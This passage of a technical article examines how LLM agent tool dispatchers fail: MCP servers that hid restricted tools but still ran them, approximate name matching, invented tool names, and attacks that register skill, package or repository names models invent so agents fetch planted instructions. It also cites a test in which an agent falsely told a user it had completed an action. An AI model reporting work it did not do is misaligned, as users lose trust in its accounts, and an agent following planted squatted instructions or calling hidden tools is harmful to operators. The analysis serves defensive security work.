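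Arguments have the same problem. A schema can require the refund amount to be a number, and OpenAI's strict mode can also enforce a maximum, but Anthropic's cannot. Neither mode can check whether the order belongs to the customer asking for the refund. The application has to check that when the call arrives, because it depends on the shop's database and on who has logged in.

The grammar applies only to the output of one model in one request. The dispatcher may also serve a second agent that runs without strict mode, or accept requests over a network. A script can send an MCP server a `tools/call` message without using a model, and structured decoding has no effect on that message.

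## A Kubernetes server that hid tools but still ran them

A `tools/call` message looks the same whether it comes from a model or a script, so the server has to check that the requested tool is allowed. Before version 3.6.0, the MCP server `mcp-server-kubernetes` did not do this. Its operators could restrict agents to certain tools, but the restriction affected only the response to `tools/list`. A caller could still run a hidden tool by sending its name in a `tools/call` message.

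Kubernetes is software that runs and manages programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. People usually control it with a command-line program, `kubectl`. The MCP server offers many of the same operations as tools, such as `kubectl_get`, which reads information about the cluster, and `kubectl_delete`, which removes things from it. Pignati (2026) put the server's downloads at more than 20,000 a week in *CVE-2026-46519*, an article for the security company NeuralTrust.

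Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security discovered the flaw. According to the official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-kubernetes Affected By Tool Access Control Bypass* (2026), GitHub reserved the identifier CVE-2026-46519 on 14 May 2026 and published the record on 11 June. GitHub's own advisory came out on 21 May. The record lists the flaw under the weakness class CWE-863, "Incorrect Authorization", with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The score assumes an attacker with low privileges who can reach the server over a network. When the record came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted a proof of concept but no attacks.

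### The two handlers

The server had three settings, which its documentation described as access controls. `ALLOW_ONLY_READONLY_TOOLS` was supposed to allow only read-only tools, of which Pignati counts eight. `ALLOW_ONLY_NON_DESTRUCTIVE_TOOLS` was supposed to exclude destructive tools, and `ALLOWED_TOOLS` took a list of tool names to allow.

Suppose an operator sets `ALLOWED_TOOLS` to `kubectl_get`, and a caller then asks for `kubectl_delete`. Each kind of request goes to its own handler, the piece of code that answers it:

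| Stage | Handler for `tools/list` | Handler for `tools/call` |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for the available tools | Names `kubectl_delete` |
| Starting point | All of the server's tools | All of the server's tools |
| Check against the setting | Removes everything except `kubectl_get` | None |
| Result | Returns a list with one tool | Runs the deletion with the server's credentials |

In terms of the three sets:

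L = A = {`kubectl_get`}

R = {`kubectl_get`, `kubectl_delete`, and every other tool in the server}

The setting changed L and left R alone. The advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026) reproduces, calls the access control "effectively cosmetic".

tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026) points out that a `tools/call` request names a tool but doesn't refer to a particular `tools/list` response. The call handler therefore can't rely on the list handler's filtering and has to work out the permitted set again for every call. Version 3.6.0 does this by applying the list's filter at the start of the call handler, which returns an error for any tool outside the set.

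The advisory reports tests on a live cluster in all three restriction modes. Each time, `kubectl_delete` was missing from the list, but a direct request for it succeeded. The printed output includes the server's confirmation that it deleted a test pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. The tests used only this tool, but the handler had no check for any tool name, so the result should hold for the others, including `exec_in_pod`, which runs commands inside a pod.

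Requiring an access token did not prevent clients from calling hidden tools, because the token controls only who can connect. The project documents set-ups in which several clients share one server over HTTP. In such a set-up, an operator might have given a team access to a server limited to `kubectl_get`, believing that nobody on the team could delete anything through it.

### How a model could come up with a hidden name

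The tests sent requests directly to the server, without a model, and no published account shows a model calling a hidden tool on it. The model would have to write the tool's name, and its MCP client would have to forward the call. A client that checks names against the tools it listed, as Answer.AI's claudette now does, would stop the call before it reached the server.

With a client that forwards everything, no attacker need be involved. There are several places a model could get the name from, although for this server all of them are inference:

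- **Public documentation.** The project's README gives the names of the restricted tools, as Pignati notes. A model could have learned them in training or could read them while looking up how the server works.
- **Sibling names.** A model that has `kubectl_get` and `kubectl_describe` can easily guess `kubectl_delete`, especially since `kubectl delete` is a standard command. A user who asks it to remove a broken pod gives it a reason to try.
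- **Earlier turns.** If the operator tightens the setting and restarts the server during a conversation, the record may still contain successful calls to the newly hidden tools, much like the false history in Czapla's tests.

A server's own instructions can also contain the names of disabled tools. SkinnyPigeon, a developer working on the data-analysis program Apache Superset, examined the instructions that its MCP server gives to models. In the version under review, disabling a tool usually removed only the line that described it. The rest of the text contained six more references to `execute_sql` and eight to `generate_chart`, many of them in step-by-step workflows. A model could therefore read instructions to use a tool that the operator had switched off. SkinnyPigeon proposed deleting every line that mentions a disabled tool, which would make a call less likely but would not block one.

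Claude called an unlisted tool unprompted in the Solveit notebook, and Gemini may do the same. *Gemini Live API unexpectedly invokes execute_code and other built in tools*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini sometimes tried to call `execute_code`, which the application had not configured, when a user's input resembled a coding task. This is only one developer's report, and it concerns a different interface.

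### A check that could not fail

The Kubernetes server had no check on calls. A defect in `cleveractors-core`, an agent library from the CleverAgents project, shows that a dispatcher can have a check and still accept an unlisted call. It came to light on 29 June 2026, when hurui200320 (2026), in *fix(agents): validate LLMAgent tool dispatch against declared tools list*, described what happened after a model requested a tool. Write s for the requested name:

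1. The dispatcher created a temporary agent to run the call, and gave it a list of allowed tools containing only s.
2. The temporary agent checked that s was one of the library's eight built-in tools.
3. It checked that s was on its list of allowed tools, and ran the function.

The last check asks whether s is in {s}, which is always true. The one before it rejects an invented name but accepts any built-in tool. Neither consults the tools that the developer declared for the original agent. If the developer had declared only `echo`, a prompt injection could still have led the agent to call `file_read`, `file_write` or `http_request`. (The temporary agent did inherit the original agent's settings for shell commands and Python code, so a developer who had switched those off kept that protection.)

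A colleague replied that the report was probably wrong, because the library already refused tools outside the allowed list. The library does have this check, but in the code hurui200320 quotes, it uses the temporary agent's list, which always contains the requested name. The colleague's suggested change to the check would have used the same list. Fortunately, the colleague also kept the fix hurui200320 had proposed, though only to give the model clearer feedback.

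That fix, in CleverThis' *fix(agents): validate tool name against declared tools list before dispatch*, collects the names of the tools declared for the original agent before any call runs. Each of the three code branches that can run a tool then checks the requested name against this set. If the name is absent, the model receives a message that the tool is unavailable.

The new tests do not fully cover the fix. In the test of the repaired dispatcher, a simulated model requests `nonexistent_tool`, which is not a built-in tool and so would not have run before the repair either. Another test requests `file_read`, but it starts with an agent whose list is already fixed, which skips the step that caused the defect. A better test would have a model request `file_read` from an agent that declares only `echo`.

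### Similar failures in other software

Restrictions that fail to stop a call turn up repeatedly in advisories and bug reports from 2026, but the causes vary. In some cases, the software checks permissions on one route and forgets another:

- `mcp-memory-service` stores memories for agents. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49291* explains that its MCP endpoint required only permission to read, even for calls to `store_memory` and `delete_memory`. The equivalent routes in its conventional web interface did check for permission to write.
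- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases supports several versions of MCP. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the code for the newest version enforced each tool's required permissions, but the code for three older versions did not. The entry dates from 18 June and gives a severity of 8.6.
- Obot is a gateway that connects users to MCP servers. Averlon's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* reports that any logged-in user who had a server's ID could connect to it and call its tools, even if the administrator had reserved it for another group. Here, the identifier that worked without permission belonged to a whole server, and the severity was 9.6.

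Elsewhere, the filter was faulty. Glama's *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026) reproduces a January note about the database company Neon's MCP server, whose code always set the read-only flag to false. Users with read-only tokens could therefore still use tools such as `delete_branch`. The agent program OpenClaw had a working filter but ran it too early. OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* describes how versions before 2026.4.20 could add bundled tools after the filter ran, so a tool that the operator had denied could remain available. This flaw has a lower severity score, 4.8.

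GitHub's MCP server had a related problem when it ran over HTTP. In *Are tools and toolsets supported when running in http mode?*, a user reports that version 0.32.0 let clients use every tool despite a setting that named only a few. SamMorrowDrums, in *feat(http): enforce static CLI flags as upper bound for per-request filtering*, proposed building a fixed set of tools from the operator's settings when the server starts. A client can ask for a smaller set in each request, but never a larger one:

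tools available to a request = tools permitted at startup ∩ tools requested by the client

This design is sturdier than two copies of a filter because no later step can restore a tool the operator has excluded. But if the operator sets no restriction at startup, the client can still request any tool.

The general pattern recurs, but the Kubernetes server is the clearest case of a correct list in front of an unrestricted call handler. Comparing the tools a server lists with the tools it runs would expose the Kubernetes flaw, but Neon's server could pass that test because a flag stuck at false affects both in the same way. To catch both flaws, a developer has to compare the listed tools and the tools that run with what the operator configured. These cases are also weak evidence of how common the problem is, since servers that handle it correctly don't get advisories.

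Some projects do document that a disabled tool cannot be called. Couchbase's *Disabling Tools* says the database company's MCP server never loads a disabled tool and returns an error if a client calls it. *Component Visibility*, part of the documentation for FastMCP, a popular framework for building MCP servers, likewise says that a disabled tool "disappears from listings and cannot be called". SkinnyPigeon was unsure whether FastMCP actually blocked such calls. If it did, SkinnyPigeon considered disabling a tool preferable to removing it from the server; otherwise, removal was the stronger guarantee.

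Even with FastMCP, a restriction can fail silently. A rule that gives both a name and a tag disables only tools that match both. A developer who writes a rule with the name `debug_info` and the tag `dangerous`, expecting it to disable tools that match either, may disable nothing and leave `debug_info` listed and callable. FastMCP also enables everything by default, though the developer can switch to a mode that permits only chosen tools.

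### Cluster permissions after the fix

Version 3.6.0 controls which tools a caller may run, but what those tools can do depends on Kubernetes permissions. The server acts through a service account, an identity with its own permissions in the cluster. A deletion therefore succeeds only if the server accepts `kubectl_delete` and the account has permission to delete the resource. If the account could only read pods, the flaw would not have let anyone delete one. But according to the advisory, servers in development and staging environments commonly run with `cluster-admin`, which gives full control of the cluster. Anyone who could reach the vulnerable endpoint on such a server could take over the cluster.

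A patched server whose account has broad permissions can also do more than its tool list suggests, particularly if one of the permitted tools is very general. On Couchbase's server, for example, an operator can disable `delete_document_by_id`, but a caller may still be able to delete data with the tool that runs queries. Couchbase's *Disabling Tools* therefore treats the database user's permissions as the authoritative control, and the server runs in read-only mode by default.

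OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* describes a later flaw in the Kubernetes server, which affected `kubectl_get`, `kubectl_describe` and `kubectl_delete` in versions before 3.9.0. Crafted arguments could get past a safety check and redirect a command, along with the operator's access token, to an attacker's server. *Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes*, an advisory from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), rates its severity at 9.8, higher than the original flaw. An operator who had installed version 3.6.0 and permitted only `kubectl_get` was still exposed, because the attack used a permitted tool. How much an attacker could do with the token would again depend on the token's permissions.

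## Misspelled names and the software that corrects them

The repaired Kubernetes server returns an error for any name outside its permitted set. When a name matches no tool, some other software infers the intended tool and runs it. This can prevent a task from failing over one wrong letter, but it also lets string-matching code choose the action. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often models write unknown names and how well they recover from a plain error.

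### How often agents name a tool they do not have

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 555 business tasks, such as processing a return or transferring money. If a model called a tool it did not have, the run could end with a `HallucinatedToolError`. In one analysis, this happened in six of 2,176 runs (0.28%).

Those runs cover only the benchmark's 136 tasks that restrict certain tools or arguments. Each of the 16 systems attempted each task once. Across all 555 tasks, the paper reports 27 such errors in 8,880 runs, or 0.30%, so the smaller sample was not unusual. The paper also gives a figure of two, which covers only the runs in which no other check recorded a failure. The systems averaged between two and eight tool calls per task, so the rate per call is lower.

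The rate varies widely between models. Of the 17 errors that the paper breaks down by system, ten came from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, six from Nemotron Super 3 120B and one from Claude Opus 5. All 17 occurred within the same set of 402 tasks, so Nemotron 3.5 Lightning failed this way on about 2.5% of that set. The other 13 of the 16 systems never did.

These counts may understate how often models wrote unknown names, because both include only runs that ended in the error. The benchmark guarantees a log entry for every attempt to use a registered tool, but not for every attempt to use a nonexistent one. If a model wrote an unknown name, received an error and then found the right tool, the run could count as a success, with no record of the mistake. Banerjee and colleagues do not say whether their software allows a second attempt. They also do not list the names the models wrote, so it is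 unclear how many were misspellings.

The agents also had short tool lists. On each turn, the software chose one area of work, such as transfers, and showed the model only that area's tools, about three on average. A post on tianpan.co, a personal blog, claims that models invent far more tool names when they have 50 or more tools, but it gives no measurements.

Reported error rates are much higher for coding agents, but most of the errors aren't wrong tool names. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found 9,595 "hallucinated" calls among 120,801, or 7.9%. More than 85% of them involved a file, folder or Python module that was missing or laid out differently from what the agent assumed. About 1% of all calls broke a tool's schema, and the paper has no separate figure for wrong tool names.

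### Tests that remove or rename the right tool

Models make many more mistakes when a test leaves out the tool they need. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) asked questions that only a tool could answer, such as the current time in a particular village, and supplied no tools. Qwen3-32B made up a tool or its output in 5.1% of cases, or 8.8% with its reasoning mode on. When the test supplied one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, the rate rose to 46.6%, or 50.7% with reasoning on.

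These rates cover more than unknown names, because the LLM that judged the answers also counted misuse of the irrelevant tool and some answers given without any call. The models were also small by current standards. The effect of training may be the more lasting result. When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason before calling tools, its failure rate with no tools rose from 34.8% to 90.2%, compared with 41.4% after the same training without the reasoning step.

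A missing tool can also cause harm when the agent calls only valid tool names. CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants, has 58 tools and 19 rules, according to *TRACE* (2026), and some of its tasks remove a tool, argument or result that the agent needs. In one case from Promptfoo's *Agent Missing-Tool Hallucination*, a rule required the assistant to open the sunshade whenever it opened the sunroof, but the test had removed `open_sunshade`. The agent opened the sunroof anyway and told the user that it had opened both. A check on tool names would have missed this error because the agent called only a listed tool.

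Renaming a tool is a gentler test, because the model can still complete the task if it reads the tool list. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) renamed tools, for example from `send_email` to `msg_dispatch`, but kept their descriptions. Four strong recent models chose a wrong or unavailable tool in 3.9–8.6% of cases with the original names and in 19.6–31.4% with the new ones. In a separate test on two smaller models, adding lookalikes such as `send_email_template` raised the error rate from 22.7% to 38.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 19.4% to 36.0% for Qwen 3.5 9B.

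Models probably misname tools because they favour certain names. Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and asked six models for a call ten times per question. On average, the name a model used most often for a question appeared in 61–78% of its answers. The stronger this preference, the more errors the model made when the real tool had a different name. Five existing methods for reducing tool errors lowered them for tools with their original names but raised them by 2 to 9 percentage points for renamed tools.

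Qi and colleagues' method detects a conflict inside the model between its habitual tool names and the listed ones, then increases the model's attention to the listed names and descriptions. It cut errors on renamed tools from 50.4% to 8.6% for Llama and from 47.5% to 7.1% for Qwen. However, it needs access to the model's internals, which most developers who use a model through an API do not have.

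### What software does with an unknown name

Six systems with documented behaviour respond to unknown tool names in different ways, and two of them are introduced here. *UrbanAgent* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that combines city services such as maps and weather. It treats an unknown name as a failed call and lets the model continue. Tool-DC, from *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), has the model choose again.

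| System | Response to an unknown name | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Ends the run with an error that lists the available tools | The run counts as a failure |
| OpenAI's sample dispatcher | Raises an "Unknown function" error | The developer's code must handle the error |
| LlamaIndex | Returns a "not found" result to the model | The model can try again |
| `cleveractors-core`, after its fix | Tells the model that the tool is unavailable | The model can try again |
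| UrbanAgent | Returns an error to the model | The model can switch tools |
| Tool-DC | Discards the call | The model chooses among tools whose calls passed the check |

None of the six tries to guess which tool the model meant. The tianpan.co post claims that most agent frameworks have permissive defaults and that some match names approximately, but it doesn't identify any of them. It uses the term "shadow call" for cases where the model writes `update_user_profile`, the software runs `update_user`, and the log records a success. A team that counts only unknown-tool errors would miss these calls, so software that corrects names can make a model look more accurate than it is.

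Stopping is the safest response for the outside world, but it can waste the work done on a long task because of a small mistake. Returning an error takes one more model call and lets the model correct itself. The dispatcher should record and limit these failures to prevent repeated guessing. UrbanAgent has a mild limit of this kind. After eight consecutive failures on the same tool, it advises the model to switch tools or report that the subtask is unavailable.

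An error that lists the valid names gives the model more information for correcting its call, and tianpan.co recommends it. The dispatcher must list only the tools it has already shown the model. If it prints its whole lookup table, one misspelled call reveals every hidden tool to the model.

Normalising capitals and punctuation, which turns `Read-Order` into `read_order`, fixes a narrow class of mistakes without guessing the intended tool. But it risks giving two tools the same name. For example, an MCP server could offer both `admin.tools.list` and `admin_tools_list`, which become identical when a client replaces dots with underscores. The client should check for such clashes when it loads the tools and refuse to normalise any name that has one.

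Tool-DC has the model itself make the repair. It splits a long tool list into groups and prompts the model for a call from each group. Ordinary code then checks that each call uses the exact name of an existing tool, the right argument names and values of the right types. The model then tries again, making its final choice from the tools that passed. Chen and colleagues report that, with 20 candidate tools, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B on two benchmarks from 29.5% to 54.6%. The gain is for the whole procedure, including the grouping, so it does not show how much the retry contributed. The procedure also takes several model calls instead of one.

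### Two edits from the opposite action

Approximate matching gives every pair of names a similarity score and accepts the best match above some threshold. One common score, which Python's standard `difflib` module calculates, is:

similarity = 2 × (number of characters that match in order) / (total characters in both names)

Suppose the online shop's agent can call `block_user`, which locks an account after suspected fraud, while only staff can unlock one. A customer forgets their password and cannot log in. The model suspects that the account is locked and calls `unblock_user`, which does not exist. The names have 12 and 10 characters, and all 10 characters of `block_user` match, so the similarity is 20/22, or 0.91. With a threshold of 0.8, the dispatcher runs `block_user` and locks an account that was in good standing.

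Later checks would probably not catch the mistake. Both actions need only a customer's ID, so the arguments are valid. `block_user` is authorised, so the call also follows the rule that every name must resolve to an authorised tool or an error. The log shows an ordinary successful call, and the model may tell the customer that the account is now unlocked.

A higher threshold does not solve the problem, as some other names show:

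| Name the model writes | Name it is compared with | Similarity | Result if the dispatcher accepts the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `blcok_user` | `block_user` | 0.90 | The intended action |
| `unblock_user` | `block_user` | 0.91 | The opposite action |
| `currency_conversion.get_rate` | `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate` | 0.89 | Today's exchange rate, not the rate on the requested date |
| `update_user_profile` | `update_user` | 0.73 | Possible changes to the wrong fields |
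| `send_email` | `msg_dispatch` | Below 0.3 | The intended action, but no sensible threshold accepts it |

The typo `blcok_user` in the first row scores lower than `unblock_user`, the opposite action, in the second. Any threshold that rejects `unblock_user` therefore also rejects `blcok_user`. Counting edits doesn't separate them either, because each is two edits from `block_user`. Both methods compare only spelling, and a short prefix such as `un` can reverse a name's meaning.

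The currency example uses names from Qi and colleagues' tests. They renamed `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup` and left a tool for the latest rate in the list. A user asked for the rate on 1 January 2022. If the model still wrote the old name, a matcher would pick the tool for the latest rate. That tool takes no date, so a dispatcher that rejects unexpected arguments would catch the mistake, but one that ignores them would return a plausible but wrong rate.

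The outcome also depends on which other tools exist. While `unblock_user` is available, the name leads to the right function. If an operator disables that tool as a precaution, the same call runs the opposite function instead. A name is often missing from the tool list because someone deliberately withheld the tool, and a matcher cannot distinguish that from a typing error.

Approximate matching is dangerous in a different way if it searches every function in the program. It can then turn a harmless misspelling into a call to an unauthorised tool. Searching only authorised tools prevents this, but still allows the `block_user` mistake. (Invented names for skills are usually far from any real name, so a spelling corrector would rarely change them.)

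### What repair can gain

The argument for repairing invalid calls is that an error can use many more steps and tokens than the failed call itself. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes in which a coding agent made an invalid call. The agent recovered in 1,120 of them, after a median of three further steps and 22,400 tokens. In the remaining 30.3%, it never retried the command correctly. The sample consists of commands with an identifiable target, such as a missing module, so it does not measure the effect of a wrong tool name.

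Agents seem to recover fairly well from choosing the wrong tool. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang et al., 2025) cut runs off partway through, added a mistaken call and let the agent continue. When the added call was to the wrong tool, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 84.2% to 82.3%. Across nine models, the drop ranged from 0.1 to 14.4 percentage points and was largest for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are old, and newer ones may well recover more often.

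Wrong argument values did more damage, with losses of up to 23.3 points. Xiong and colleagues explain that agents can often tell when they have chosen the wrong tool, but tend to trust the response to a call with a wrong value. This is a reason to avoid silent correction, because the model can see that something went wrong when `unblock_user` returns an error, whereas a successful response from `block_user` looks like progress.

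Software can provide most of the benefit of correcting a name by reporting the error clearly, without guessing which name the agent meant. Shan and colleagues' StateMirror checks a coding agent's call before it runs and reports the exact mismatch. In one example, an agent tries to import `env` from a module that contains only `Env`. StateMirror leaves the import unchanged and warns the agent, which can then decide what to do. Agents corrected 95.0% of invalid calls after such warnings in a controlled test and 97.8% in live runs. On 79 affected tasks, the warnings cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, and the agents still solved as many tasks.

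In CRM-Agent-Bench, even a perfect corrector would have rescued at most 27 of 8,880 runs. Correction could help more with a weaker model such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, or after a developer has renamed several tools. But a tool's new name may be spelled nothing like the old one, in which case approximate matching would not find it.

### Corrections that are safe enough

A developer who renames `send_email` to `msg_dispatch` can declare the old name as an alias. This deals with the habit that Qi and colleagues measured, and a person who understands both names has decided that they mean the same thing. The dispatcher would then handle each call as follows:

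1. It looks for a tool with exactly the name that the model wrote.
2. If there is none, it looks for that name in a fixed table of aliases, each of which leads to one particular function.
3. It checks whether the current user and task permit that function, and whether the arguments fit it, as if the model had written the new name.
4. It records both names and runs the function. If any step fails, it returns an error.

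The check in step 3 must be new because an earlier decision may have concerned a different tool. A person who approved a call to `unblock_user` has not approved a call to `block_user`. An approval screen should therefore show the function that will run after any correction, and its arguments.

If a new tool takes a name that was previously an alias, step 1 would send calls meant for the old tool to the new one. The developer should reject such a clash at startup. When an operator disables a tool, calls to its aliases should return an error rather than run a substitute tool.

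An approximate match is still useful as a suggestion. The dispatcher can return an error that lists `block_user` as a similar name, and the model can compare that tool's description with what the customer wanted. The model may still choose badly, so the new call needs the same checks as any other. For an action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting an account or sending money, asking the user is better than letting the model act on a suggestion. Read-only tools carry less risk, but a wrong match can still give the user a false answer, as in the exchange-rate example.

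## Invented skill and repository names that attackers register first

Squatting threatens any agent that looks up skills, packages or repositories in a public registry, because looking up an invented name fails only until somebody registers it. The attack begins when a model keeps giving users the same invented name. An attacker notices and publishes something harmful under that name. Later, another user makes a similar request, and an agent supplies the name and downloads what the attacker published. The attacker needs no access to the user's messages, files or accounts.

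Suppose a developer at the online shop lets a coding agent use `install_skill`, and the agent passes it an invented skill name. The call passes the dispatcher's check on tool names because `install_skill` is listed, authorised and correctly spelled, and the invented name is only an argument. The registry then resolves the invented name to a download, whose instructions or code can use the agent's permissions.

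### Invented package names

Researchers first studied the problem with packages, the bundles of code that programmers install from registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* how Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noted which nonexistent packages they named repeatedly. One was `huggingface-cli`, a mistake for `huggingface[cli]`. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. According to the security company Aikido, Alibaba had copied the install command for the invented name into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

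In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that a model has invented. The older practice of typosquatting relies on people mistyping the names of real packages. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, cites a study in which 19.7% of the packages that models named were missing from the registries. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* gives an everyday example in which a program failed and the AI assistant recommended installing a package that PyPI didn't have.

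An invented name can also spread without an attacker. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered `react-codeshift`, an npm name that a model had apparently blended from the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the name had spread to 237 repositories through AI-written skills. Aikido found that real agents were trying to run the package.

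### Fifteen thousand requests for a skill

An attacker can abuse a skill without writing any code, because its main file contains instructions in ordinary language that the agent reads and follows. Skills are newer than packages. Anthropic published the standard for them in December 2025, and one registry, SkillsMP, already lists more than 1.7 million. Few people can browse a catalogue of that size, so many ask an agent to recommend a skill.

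Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, measured how often a recommended skill does not exist. They sent 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations, four standalone models and eight agents. A third of the prompts came from questions on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. The rest contained descriptions of popular published skills, so each had a correct answer. All but one configuration could search the web, and the prompts told the model to name no skill if it was unsure.

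A name counted as invented only if it failed two checks. The researchers looked for it in an index of several registries and public collections, then searched GitHub for a skill file with that name. Every configuration invented names, at rates from 6.5% to 62.0%, where:

rate = (distinct recommended names that do not exist) / (all distinct recommended names)

This rate counts each distinct name once, however often the model gives it, so it does not measure how likely a request is to produce an invented name. Suppose an agent answers 100 requests, recommending the same real skill 90 times and a different invented one in each of the other ten answers. Ten of its 11 distinct names are invented, so its rate is 91%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong. If it instead gave one invented name 90 times and ten different real names once each, its rate would be 1/11, or 9%, although 90% of its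 answers would be wrong.

Some of the results need to be read with this in mind:

| Configuration | Distinct names | Invented names | Rate | Prompts with no skill named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,602 | 363 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-mini | 4,677 | 1,193 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,039 | 2,982 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 234 | 81 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
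| OpenCode with Ministral-3 8B | 4,830 | 2,994 | 62.0% | 81.8% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an invention rate of 34.6%, but it named a skill in response to only 9.1% of the prompts, so fewer than one prompt in ten produced an invented name. Sonnet 4.6 on its own named skills far more often and invented 2,982 names.

Yuan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4-mini's low rate mainly to its silence on half of the prompts. That explanation doesn't fit well, because OpenClaw with the same model was silent slightly more often and had almost four times the rate. The two configurations used different search tools and surrounding software, either of which might explain the gap.

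The average rate was 43.1% on the forum questions and 29.4% on the skill descriptions. Many forum questions have no matching skill, so the models should have named none. But models also invented names for the skill descriptions, where a suitable skill exists. Typical inventions were task descriptions, such as `file-system-operations`, and familiar product names, such as `visual-studio-code`, that nobody had published as skills.

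Larger models in the same family sometimes did better. Ministral-3's rate fell from 51% with 8 billion parameters to 30% with 14 billion, on a smaller set of prompts. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made little difference and mostly replaced one invented name with another. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data extends past the release of the standard, still had a rate of 36.7% without web search.

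### How predictable the names are

An attacker has to register a name before the victim's agent produces it, so how consistently an agent repeats an invented name matters more than how often it invents one. Yuan and colleagues ran 500 of the prompts ten times on each of seven configurations and identified the most frequent invented name for each prompt that produced any. Sonnet 4.6 produced that name in 7.8 of the ten runs on average, and in all ten runs for 53% of these prompts. The open-weight models produced theirs in only 1.5 to 2.0 runs on average.

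The invented recommendations were also concentrated in a small set of names. Fifty names accounted for 96% of Sonnet 4.6's invented recommendations in this test, and 500 accounted for 57% across all seven configurations. These figures probably overstate how many recommendations an attacker could capture by registering those names, because the researchers ranked the names and measured their coverage on the same answers. The same 50 names may cover far fewer of the invented recommendations when users ask different questions.

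Different models sometimes invent the same name. Of 5,669 distinct invented names, 410 came from at least two configurations, and in the repetition test six models independently produced the same name. Real packages on PyPI or npm already had 851 of the invented names, including 126 of the 410 shared ones, which suggests that models reuse package names they already know.

Yuan and colleagues' analysis of names shared between configurations seems to cover only part of their data. It counts 5,669 distinct invented names, 92.8% of which appeared in only one configuration, but the invented names in their results for each configuration add up to more than 18,000, far too many for a set with so little sharing. The paper also reports that the 410 shared names make up 15.3% of "hallucination events", but the arithmetic fits a count in which each name appears once per configuration. If so, the figure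 doesn't measure how often users received those names.

Filters for misspellings rarely catch these invented names. The median distance to the nearest real skill name was six edits, and only 9.3% of the invented names were close enough to look like ordinary typing errors.

### Requests to clone a repository

A GitHub address includes the owner's account name and the repository name, but people often remember only the repository. If a user asks an agent to clone (download a copy of) a project without naming the owner, the agent is left to guess the owner. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call exploiting such guesses "HalluSquatting".

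They first asked six models for the command to clone each of 15 popular repositories, 100 times per model. For five projects from 2013 to 2018, the models gave the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers on average. For ten projects from 2025, they did so in 92.4%. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a recent project, the model never gave the right owner. (The abstract puts the maximum for repositories at 85%, and SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* repeats that figure, but the detailed results are higher.)

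An attacker can't always exploit a wrong owner name, because the account may already belong to somebody unrelated or the model may output a placeholder such as `username`. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, the owner name was one that anyone could still have registered.

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap between old and recent projects to the models' training data. Newer models' training data will include many of the projects from 2025, but these models will have the same difficulty with projects that become popular after their training ends, when many people want to try them.

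Agents can make up for this by searching the web. Spira and colleagues tested Cursor CLI, a command-line coding agent, with several models and phrasings. When the agent searched first, 93.4% of its clone commands were correct. When it did not, 99.1% were wrong. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address.

Whether an agent searched depended on the model and on small differences in the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to clone one of the projects, while Gemini 3 Flash nearly always did. When asked to print the command to clone it, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs and Gemini in 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 never named the wrong owner in 155 valid runs on recent projects, although 72.3% of its answers had been wrong without a search tool.

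Yuan and colleagues found that web search did not prevent invented skill names. This is compatible with the repository result, because a search for a project usually finds its own page, which shows the owner. A search for `file-system-operations` finds many pages about file systems, which the model may take as proof that the skill exists. Search can also fail for repositories. One of the ten recent projects shared its name with another, and asking for its clone command produced a wrong address in about half of runs even when the agents searched.

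### Downloading a resource and acting on it

Skill requests can go wrong even when the user copies a name from the catalogue. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw and similar personal assistants, gives each skill a display name for people and a separate identifier for installation, and the two can be quite different. An assistant may convert the display name into an identifier that nobody has registered, or drop a word from the name while converting it.

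Using OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Spira and colleagues requested each of 14 skills ten times. In 127 of the 140 trials, or 90.7%, the assistant settled on an identifier that an attacker could have registered. For one very popular skill, a single unregistered identifier would have received 38 of 40 requests across four models.

A download does no harm if the agent ignores the instructions inside. Spira and colleagues therefore measured two stages, whether the agent fetched the planted resource and whether it then did what the resource told it to do. The overall rate is the product of the two:

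overall rate = (share of trials that fetched the resource) × (share of those in which the instructions succeeded)

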